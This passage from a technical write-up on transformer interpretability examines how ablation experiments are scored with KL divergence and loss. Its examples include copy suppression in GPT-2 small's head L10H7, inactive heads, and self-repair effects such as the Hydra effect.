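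1. **Attention.** Keep the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model, just before the head, rates most likely to come next. Replace the other vectors with their means.
2. **Output.** Keep only the part of each vector that lies along the unembedding direction of its own token, which is the direction that directly changes that token's logit. Discard that part too if it would raise the logit.

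In the "love and" example, what survives is the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love".

The score has the same form as the proportion explained in path patching:

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

Here $\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence from the clean predictions when only the proposed mechanism remains, and $\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}$ is the average when the head's whole direct effect is mean-ablated. If $\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}$ were zero, the mechanism would reproduce the head's entire effect and score 100%. In an ordinary ablation, a KL divergence of zero would instead mean that removing the head made no measurable difference.

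| Restrictions applied | Measure | Positions | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | KL divergence | All | 76.9% |
| Output only | KL divergence | All | 81.1% |
| Attention only | KL divergence | All | 95.2% |
| Both | KL divergence | The 1% where ablation has the largest KL | 88.1% |
| Both | Net change in loss | All | 82% |
| Both | Absolute change in loss | All | 45% |

The output restriction causes most of the loss, 18.9 percentage points on its own compared with 4.8 for the attention restriction. Together they cause a loss of 23.1 points, close to the sum of the two, so they hardly interact. Some of the loss probably comes from close variants of the attended token. For example, keeping only the direction for "prisons" discards much of the head's effect on "prison".

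The attention restriction has little effect partly because it is loose. After 1,000 tokens of text, 5% is about 50 tokens, and the test leaves the head's attention to all of them unchanged.

### How a few positions and the baseline affect the score

The score is a weighted average. Let $M_i$ be the KL divergence at position $i$ under the baseline ablation and $K_i$ the divergence with the mechanism kept. Then

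$$1-\frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i M_i}=\sum_i\frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}\left(1-\frac{K_i}{M_i}\right).$$

The overall score weights each position by the divergence the baseline ablation causes there. Suppose the ablation causes a divergence of 1 nat at one position and 0.001 nats at each of 99 others. If the mechanism explains 80% of the effect at the first position and nothing at the others, the overall score is 72.8%.

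The real data are skewed in the same direction, but less strongly. The team sorted positions into 100 equal groups by the size of the baseline divergence. The mechanism explained 88.1% of the head's effect in the top group, so the figure for the other 99 groups combined must be below the overall 76.9%. The weighting is reasonable if the aim is to explain the head's largest effects, but the result does not mean that copy suppression explains the head at 76.9% of positions.

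The baseline matters just as much. If the mechanism leaves a divergence of 0.00231 nats, a baseline of 0.005 nats gives 53.8%, one of 0.01 gives 76.9%, and one of 0.02 gives 88.5%. A more disruptive replacement value can therefore make an explanation look better without improving it.

For this reason, similar percentages from different studies may not be comparable. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) uses a ratio of the same form to score reconstructions of whole attention layers, and reports 85% for layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. That ratio uses loss instead of KL divergence, and its baseline is zero ablation of the layer, so the 85% can't be compared directly with the 76.9%.

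### Why the loss gives both 82% and 45%

The team repeated the calculation using the change in loss instead of the KL divergence. They computed a net version, which averages the signed changes so that increases and decreases cancel, and an absolute version, which averages their absolute values.

Two invented positions show how far apart these can be:

| | Loss change, direct effect ablated | Loss change, mechanism kept |
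|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Position 2 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Sum | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Sum without signs | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The net score is 80% and the absolute score is 44%. The mechanism recovers only half of the change at one position and about a third at the other, but the remaining errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

The team found that ablating L10H7's direct effect improves the prediction almost as often as it worsens it, so there could be a lot of such cancellation. Harmful direct effects are common outside negative heads too, since most heads in the last three layers have them on more than a quarter of tokens. The 82% therefore shows that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average benefit, but it is weak evidence of how well copy suppression matches the head token by token.

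The team attributes the 45% mainly to the many positions where the head is not very useful. At the 1% of positions where the loss changes most, the absolute score is 73.3%.

They also point to the low weight KL divergence gives unlikely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 and ablating the head raises its logit by 1. If that token comes next, the loss falls by almost 1 nat, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00007. The attention restriction tends to discard effects like this because it keeps only tokens that are already relatively likely under the model. This lowers the loss score but barely affects the KL score. The team did find more positions with a small KL divergence and a sizeable change in loss than the reverse.

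Another reason for the gap is that KL divergence grows with the square of small logit changes, while the change in loss is proportional to them. If the mechanism leaves logit errors half as large as the changes from the full ablation, it scores 75% by KL divergence but 50% by absolute loss. A KL score of 76.9% would mean logit errors about 48% as large as the full ablation's changes, and an absolute loss score of about 52%.

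That is close to the observed 45%. The calculation assumes that the mechanism falls short by the same fraction everywhere, which is surely false, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from squaring. It also makes the 77% figure less impressive, because an explanation can score that high by KL divergence and still miss nearly half of the head's effect on the logits.

### Other heads and a stricter test

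If the test measures copy suppression specifically, heads with other functions should score low on it. The team ran it on every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 had the highest score, but the attention and output restrictions also recovered more than 50% for many other heads. For example, a late head that copies likely tokens would probably keep much of its effect under the attention restriction. The 76.9% should be compared with those scores, not with zero.

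How the team developed the test is another reason for caution. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the project by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, describes how they ran a version of the ablation on OpenWebText, looked for cases it missed that seemed to be copy suppression, and adjusted the rules to include them. They repeated this until the test captured everything that looked like copy suppression to them. This is a sensible way to discover a mechanism, and it is how they noticed the close variants, but it also fits the definition to the behaviour it is meant to explain. A score on new text, with the rules fixed in advance, would be stronger evidence.

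A stricter test showed a bigger gap in the explanation. The main test keeps the head's real attention to likely tokens, so it doesn't test why the head attends to them. For the stricter test, the team recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction. If the head attends to "love" simply because the stream predicts "love", that part should be enough to reproduce the effect. It recovered only 25% of the effect, even though the team left the head's outputs unrestricted.

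They then widened the direction to include close variants of each token and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the score to 61%. The fit added many adjustable parameters, but they tested it on separate data.

The remaining failures are the 57 of 6,000 cases where the divergence from the original model was still at least 0.1 nats. In 39 of those, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think these are mostly copy suppression that their recalculation failed to detect. That seems more plausible than the head having a second function, but it means they understand what the head does better than what triggers it. They call this the main limitation of the project.

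### The second negative head

GPT-2 small's other negative name mover, L11H10, also does copy suppression, one layer later. It has less to suppress when L10H7 has already lowered "love", so it can partly take over when L10H7 is ablated.

To measure the indirect effect, the team mean-ablated only L10H7's indirect paths, so its suppression of "love" still reaches the output directly. L11H10, however, receives a stream in which "love" still looks likely, and suppresses it again. This double suppression should raise the loss.

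To check this, they repeated the experiment with the connection from L10H7 to L11H10 left intact. The rise in loss was about half as large, so this connection could account for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on loss. But the KL divergence barely changed, which the team found surprising and did not explain.

The other indirect paths may change the predictions substantially but help about as often as they hurt. They would then make up most of the KL divergence but contribute less to the average loss, while the double suppression would contribute less to the KL divergence and more to the loss. Testing this would require breaking down both measures by position. Either way, the close relation between KL divergence and loss that justified using KL for the direct path doesn't hold for the indirect paths.

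### Evidence from later studies

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) independently tested what the two negative heads do, using prompts that contain a false statement, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small nearly always repeats the false answer. L10H7 and L11H10 favour the true answer more than any other heads do, by lowering the logit of the false one. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced this finding.

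The heads might detect falsehoods or suppress any repeated answer. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested both ideas by scaling the two heads' attention to the earlier answer. The unmodified model gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts containing a false statement. Setting the attention to zero reduced this to 65, and multiplying it by five raised it to 5,032. When they made the same change to random heads in the same layers, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood.

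They then put the true answer in the prompt instead. If the heads detected falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference. But with five times the attention, the model gave the true answer less than 90% of the time, and with ten times, less than 70%. This is good evidence for general copy suppression, although large multipliers can push attention weights above 1, which never happens in normal use. At 100 times the normal attention, the model gave only 70 true answers on the original prompts.

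Another result from Campregher and colleagues suggests that the heads remove a wrong answer without supplying the right one. In 62% of the prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name. With ten times the attention, the model gave the true answer in 71% of those cases and in 23% of the rest. They also found that how much the heads contributed depended on the kind of answer, such as a place or a language, which a single average like 76.9% can't show.

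Kissane and colleagues also identified L10H7, after training sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a large set of directions, each ideally with one meaning. In layer 10 they found directions that respond to earlier occurrences of a token and lower its logit, and L10H7 was the top contributor to them. However, they inspected all 144 heads and estimated that about 90% perform at least two tasks. They call this inspection method a rough heuristic, but if the estimate is about right, heads with one main task are unusual, and the success with L10H7 may not extend to most other heads.

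The evidence from other models is more mixed. *Copy Suppression* repeated its analysis of attention weights on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among that model's three most negative heads on the Mary and John task. The paper found weaker examples in the Pythia models. In larger models, it found no head whose output matched the unembedding directions as cleanly as L10H7's.

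*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a similar pattern in small networks trained to sort lists, where one head copies tokens and another suppresses them. The suppressing head seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's output. But the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read that output, whereas L10H7 responds to a prediction that is already in the residual stream.

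Why such heads form is still uncertain. The 2023 paper offers three theories. The heads might correct naive copying by earlier layers, or reduce overconfidence in general. In models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, they might also cancel a tendency to predict the current token again. The last theory can't be the whole explanation, because such heads also form in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

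*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) supports the first theory by following training in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each finished model, the study picks the head whose mean ablation most weakens the preference for the correct name over the repeated one, then traces that head back through training. Copying of the repeated name already hurts performance when the model is at its worst on the task, and suppression develops later. Suppression helps here because it makes the wrong name less likely. However, the study chose each head for its role at the end of training, so it could have missed a different head that did the suppressing earlier.

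## What a zero divergence establishes

If the KL divergence between a clean and an ablated run is exactly zero, the two runs give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The ablation must then have changed every logit by the same amount (possibly zero), since only a shared shift leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The result applies to one position, on one input, with one replacement value, and with the rest of the network recomputed after the ablation. If any of these four conditions changes, the divergence may no longer be zero.

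An exact zero does reveal something about the state just before the logits. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restate a theorem about models with identical next-token distributions. Under a condition on how varied their vectors are, the models' final vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map. A clean and an ablated run share an unembedding matrix, which gives a stronger result. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the two normalized final vectors and $w_i$ the column of $W_U$ for token $i$. Equal distributions require

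$$(h-h')^{\top}(w_i-w_j)=0\quad\text{for all tokens } i,j.$$

If the differences $w_i-w_j$ span the whole space, then $h=h'$. The streams could still differ before normalization, for example in length, and could differ in almost any way in earlier layers.

### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest condition to change is the position where the divergence is measured. A head at "Mary" can write information that only a later head at "to" reads. Ablating the first head then leaves the prediction right after "Mary" unchanged but alters the one after "to".

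Whether an ablation changes a network's output can depend on the replacement value, even when the network's algorithm is fully known. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer compiled from a written program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head information about position, and the head uses nothing else from it. That information is the same at a given position in every prompt, so resampling the connection from another prompt changes nothing. Zeroing the connection deletes the position information, which the program needs. Earlier researchers had found that three circuit-finding methods failed to recover the correct circuit for this network. Miller and colleagues point out that the methods used or approximated resampling, while the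 circuit treated as correct assumed zeros. When they used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The divergence can also be zero because the rest of the network compensates, as when head B made up exactly for the loss of head A in the two-head model. But an important head can have no ablation effect even if nothing compensates for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealized model whose components add independently to the output. Deleting a component measures how much it contributes on the current prompt, while patching in its output from another prompt measures how much its contribution differs between the two prompts, and neither measurement limits the other.

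For example, suppose two heads add to the logit gap between answers X and Y, and neither reads the other's output:

| | Rest of the network | Head 1 | Head 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Prompt Q | −2 | +4 | +4 | +6 |

Zeroing either head on P doesn't change the gap. On Q, it lowers the gap from 6 to 2, so X is still the preferred answer. But copying either head's output from Q into the run on P raises the gap from −2 to 2 and reverses the answer. Someone who only zeroed single heads and checked the preferred answer would conclude that neither head matters.

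An ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from a layer's activations, and then ablate the direction the probe uses. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after each such ablation, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. A near-zero drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the information, since the information was still there. Jiang then repeatedly found and deleted the directions that carried it, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from deleting random subspaces of the same dimension. Most of the model's performance on the task depended on representations that had looked irrelevant.

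Replacing a head's whole output with a constant removes all the information about the prompt in that output. Other components may still carry the same information, so the model's prediction may depend on it even if the divergence is zero.

### Heads that are inactive on some inputs

The choice of input matters in larger models too. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) zeroed head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. The loss barely changed on Wikipedia text but rose clearly on code from GitHub.

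On Wikipedia text, the head gives most of its attention to the first token, which contributes a vector close to zero, so the head's output is small and zeroing it makes little difference. On code, the head attends to other tokens and its output is useful.

Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences drawn from a set of 64 characters. After any of three "trigger" characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. After any of the other 61, the next character's probabilities depended only on the current character, so the MLP layer could predict them alone. The attention head became active on the triggers and dormant elsewhere. If researchers tested the head only on the 61 ordinary characters, it would seem to do almost nothing.

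Such heads are common. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, they could zero about 12% of a model's heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The share ranged from 5.8% to 20.6% between models. In most models, the best way to find these heads was to look for outputs that were small compared with those of other heads in the same layer. When the researchers selected heads by their attention to the first token, they found only 4.6% on average.

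The method chooses the heads separately for each input, and a head that is inactive on one question may be needed for the next. These results therefore don't mean that 12% of the heads are useless. Accuracy is also a much weaker test than KL divergence.

### Zero on average

KL divergence is never negative, so an average of exactly zero means that the divergence is zero in every tested case. For the same reason, a very small average limits how large the individual values can be. If the average over 1,000 positions is $10^{-6}$ nats, the divergence cannot exceed 0.001 nats at any position, and it can exceed $10^{-4}$ nats at no more than 1% of them.

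The average change in loss or logit difference can be zero because increases and decreases cancel, as they partly do for L10H7. Even if the loss didn't change at any position, the distributions could still differ, because the ablation could have moved probability among tokens that didn't come next.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference on average. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt, the middle half of the results spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme percentages are possible when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, since the calculation divides by it. But the wide spread in the middle half means that the circuit also fails to match the model on many ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend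 reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### Close to zero and the rarest tokens

A divergence that is merely close to zero gives much weaker guarantees about rare tokens. Suppose an ablation lowers one token's probability from $p=10^{-6}$ to $q=10^{-8}$, and the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they had. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\approx 4.6\times10^{-6}-1.0\times10^{-6}=3.6\times10^{-6}\text{ nats}.$$

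Yet when that token does come next, the loss rises by $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

If the clean model's probability is right, the token appears once in a million positions, and the small divergence is a fair summary of the average increase in loss. But if the token follows this text once in a thousand times, the average loss rises by 0.0046 nats, about 1,300 times the KL divergence. This could matter for a specialist term whose probability the model already underestimates.

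A change to many rare tokens at once is easier to detect. If 50,000 tokens each fell from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$, together they would lose almost 5% of the total probability, and the divergence would be 0.18 nats.

Nielsen and colleagues prove how far the logits can move when the KL divergence is small. They subtract the average logit from each model's logits and define the squared logit distance $d^2$ as the average, over inputs, of the sum of squared differences between the two models' logits. For any two models of the softmax type,

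$$d^2\ge 2\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

A small logit distance therefore guarantees a small KL divergence. The reverse guarantee needs a further condition: both models must give every token a probability of at least $\tau$ on essentially every input, for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1/3. Then

$$d^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here KL is also an average over inputs. In the single-token example, the squared logit distance is about 21 even though the divergence is 3.6 millionths of a nat. With $\tau=10^{-8}$, the theorem's upper bound on the squared distance is about 490,000, which is too loose to be of much use.

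A large vocabulary makes this problem unavoidable. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so $\tau$ can't exceed about $2\times10^{-5}$, and real models give many tokens far less probability than that. Even at that maximum, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 24 million. The bound is useful only if the KL divergence is small compared with $\tau$. Nielsen and colleagues show that no proof could improve much on this dependence, and that switching to the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't help.

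Their experiments compare trained "student" models with the "teacher" they learn to imitate. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved the teacher's internal structure better than students trained to minimize KL divergence. The two inequalities also hold for a clean and an ablated run, since they depend only on logits and probabilities. But the experiments don't show how often ablations cause large logit changes with little KL divergence.

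### Removing a component or keeping only a mechanism

Zero divergence after an ordinary ablation is evidence against the component's importance. If the experimenter instead removes everything except a proposed mechanism, as in the test of copy suppression, the same result is evidence for that mechanism.

Miller and colleagues list four tests of a circuit, two of which start from a corrupted prompt. In terms of divergence, a circuit that fully explains a behaviour should give these results:

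| Starting run | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Large divergence from the clean run |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | No divergence from the clean run |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | No divergence from the clean run |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | No divergence from the corrupted run |

A component that passes a test for sufficiency may fail a test for necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where either of two heads can do a job alone, so each head is sufficient for the output, but the model doesn't need both.

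Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. To test preservation, they checked whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. To test removal, they ablated the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's score was statistically independent of the full model's. In a third test, they looked for unnecessary connections.

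Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained transformers, the induction circuit passed two and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none, although the discovered circuits were far better than random parts of the network.

The preservation test counts how often a circuit does better than the model, regardless of the margin, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails. A circuit that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half could pass, but an average KL divergence would detect its errors.

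Restoring a component is also different from keeping only that component. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measured how the numbers of Bs and Cs in a prompt changed Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. When all the Bs came first, zeroing one head removed about 91% of the effect. When all the Cs came first, zeroing 12 heads removed 66%. They also replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite counts, which reproduced much of the effect. But the rest of the model was still running, so this doesn't prove that the chosen heads could produce the effect alone.

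### The same output from a different computation

Neither kind of zero shows that the network computes its answer in the same way as before. After a removal, other components, including backup heads that were inactive in the clean run, may produce the same answer in a different way. A preservation test has a similar weakness. In the two-head model, keeping B and ablating A everywhere gives a divergence of zero, even though B writes nothing in the clean run.

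Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation result shows how a particular intervention changes a particular measure on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the ablated circuit is the only one that could explain the behaviour, or that the result will hold on other kinds of prompts.

Even very small networks can have many alternative explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that multiple circuits reproduced the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have multiple interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

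Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the different circuits they had found for the copying task work in different ways. The results suggest that these circuits reflect one underlying computation. To check that the tests could detect a difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference. Two circuits with the same output can therefore reflect either one computation or two.

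### Surviving every combination of ablations

A stricter approach requires zero divergence for each of many different ablations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version of this idea, in which a part of a network counts as unimportant on an input only if removing it fully or partly, alone or with other unimportant parts, does not change the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this standard to a whole language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. About 10,000 of the pieces were in use, and on average about 205 mattered at any one position. A second network estimates each piece's importance $g$, from 0 to 1, at each position. An ablation may then multiply the piece by any number $m$ with

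$$g\le m\le 1.$$

The experimenter can scale a piece with $g=0$ to any strength from zero to full, but must leave a piece with $g=1$ unchanged. The KL divergence from the original output should stay small for every permitted combination of strengths.

This rule is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant in a single joint test. But removing only the first lowers the logit by 2, and halving it lowers the logit by 1, so both pieces count as important under the stricter rule.

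Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of why the joint test is too weak. For each training input, someone could invent a separate piece that reproduces the model's output on that input, and label it important only for that input. Removing all the other pieces would then give zero divergence on every training input. But the pieces would amount to a lookup table, and no one would learn anything from them about how the model works. The stricter rule excludes this because the pieces for other inputs would interfere whenever the test left some of them in place.

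The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still explain the outputs on both inputs.

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues used random combinations and also searched for the most damaging ones. With random combinations, the loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The search did far more damage:

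| Search steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The pieces therefore don't meet the strict standard yet. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that the pieces should meet it completely, because a thorough search can find ways to combine tiny amounts of noise from unused parts into a large effect. The researchers suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to perform, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

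### What a finite sample can rule out

A zero on every tested prompt also leaves open how many untested prompts the ablation would affect. If it affects a fraction $f$ of all prompts, the chance that $n$ independently chosen prompts include none of them is $(1-f)^n$. With 3,000 prompts, this chance is 5% when

$$f=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx0.00100.$$

If all 3,000 prompts show no effect, we can say with 95% confidence that the ablation affects at most about 0.1% of prompts from the same source. For $n$ prompts, this limit is approximately $3/n$, so ruling out effects on more than one prompt in a million takes about three million prompts. The calculation assumes that the computed zeros are true zeros, but rounding can turn a small nonzero divergence into zero.

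This limits how often an effect occurs, but not how large it is. If one prompt in a thousand had a divergence of 5 nats and the rest had none, the average would be 0.005 nats. If that prompt's divergence were 5,000 nats, the average would be 5 nats. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the same sample limits its average to about 0.001.

The prompts must also be independent. In three of the four letter orderings that Li and colleagues tested, the counts fix the whole prompt, so all rows in a batch with the same counts are identical. They note that such repeats provide no information about variation between prompts. Neighbouring tokens in a document cause a milder version of this problem. For example, 3,000 positions from six documents might contain little more information than six independent samples, and finding no effect in six samples only limits the affected share to about 39%.

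The limit also rises if researchers test many heads and pick out those that showed no effect. To have 95% confidence in the limits for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once, they can divide the 5% error rate by 144. With 3,000 prompts per head, the limit for each head then rises from 0.10% to about 0.27%.

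## Experiments on components that compensate for an ablation

In the two-head model, head B compensates exactly for the loss of head A, so ablating A everywhere changes nothing. Trained language models also compensate for ablations, though usually only in part and by amounts that vary a lot between tokens. Most experiments on this compensation measure one or two logits instead of a KL divergence, but an ablation can leave those logits nearly unchanged and still change the rest of the distribution.

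### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each require a fact to complete, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention and MLP layer, they measured the direct and total effect on the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely. They took replacement values from the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts.

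For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two effects were also poorly correlated except in late layers, where ablation can affect few subsequent layers. Ranking layers by the effect of ablating them would therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by what each adds to the logit in the clean run.

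To find out why, the team ablated one attention layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In the examples they show, attention layer 20 added much more to the top token's logit after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the direct effects of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many later MLP layers lower the top token's logit in the clean run, and they lowered it less after the team ablated the attention layer that had raised it.

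These two responses have different implications for what the ablated layer does. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component's output, normally equal to $u$, and $f$ is the response of everything after it:

- **Erasure:** $f=-x$. The output is 0 whether or not the component is there.
- **Self-repair:** $f=0$ in the clean run and $f=u$ when $x$ is missing. The output is $u$ either way.

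The total effect is zero under both erasure and self-repair. That score is a reasonable summary of the component's role under erasure, since its contribution never reaches the output. But it is misleading under self-repair, where the component supplies the whole output in the clean run.

Compensation in the Chinchilla model was strongest after ablations at middle layers, where later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more of the compensation after ablations at early layers, and MLP layers contributed more after ablations at late layers, including nearly all of it at layer 23.

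Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads form because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it.

### Self-repair of single heads

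Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and factual recall is a narrow task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead, on ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next, after subtracting the average logit, and defined

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

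where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. If the logit instead fell by 0.7, the value would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because the later components are doing worse than before.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families had positive self-repair on average. Each head's average covers only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

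The averages also hide a lot of variation. Ablating a single head in Pythia-410M sometimes lowered the correct token's logit by the head's full direct effect, sometimes barely changed it, and sometimes raised it. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the change in logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. An experimenter therefore can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a typical repair factor.

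Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches can often tolerate this, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

Part of the repair comes from a small number of MLP neurons that erase less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

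Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same task and that the first one to do it leaves less for the others to do, so there may be no dedicated spares. Two findings support this. The backup heads from the Mary and John task themselves copy names on other text, and they also start copying if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, their impression is that other heads don't compensate for ablated induction heads in this way, so the idea can't explain every kind of head.

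### Repair by the final normalization

Some self-repair happens without any later attention head or MLP changing its output. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they ablated attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after those heads.

Let $S$ be the factor by which the normalization divides the stream in the clean run, and $S'$ the factor in the ablated run. If nothing else reacts, the ablated logit is the clean logit plus $\Delta\text{DE}$, all multiplied by $S/S'$. Subtracting the clean logit gives

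$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Then $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and the normalization amplifies what is left.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale restores 0.29 of the lost 0.5, or 58%.

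But the normalization also amplifies the logits of competing tokens, so it restores much less of the distribution. Say the only serious competitor has a logit of 13 and the head adds nothing to it. Ignoring all other tokens:

| | Correct token | Competitor | Gap | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Head ablated, scale frozen | 14.5 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.0149 |
| Head ablated, scale recomputed | 14.79 | 13.26 | 1.53 | 0.0131 |

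Rescaling repairs 58% of the correct token's logit but removes only 12% of the KL divergence. The evidence that later components change their outputs doesn't depend on the measure. But repair percentages based on a single logit, including the 70% for Chinchilla, don't show what percentage of a divergence is removed.

This rescaling depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with each token's percentage clipped to between 0 and 100. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure a rough indication. To limit the problem, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization.

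### Conditional Co-Ablation

A backup head that does little in the clean run is hard to find by ablating heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) looks for heads whose importance grows after other heads are ablated.

In the first experiment, ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

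That drop concerns only two logits, but the method itself uses the whole distribution. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of heads already removed, here the name movers, and $u$ another head. Write $\delta z_u$ for the change in logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}$ for the change from ablating it when $\mathcal{S}$ is already gone. The score is

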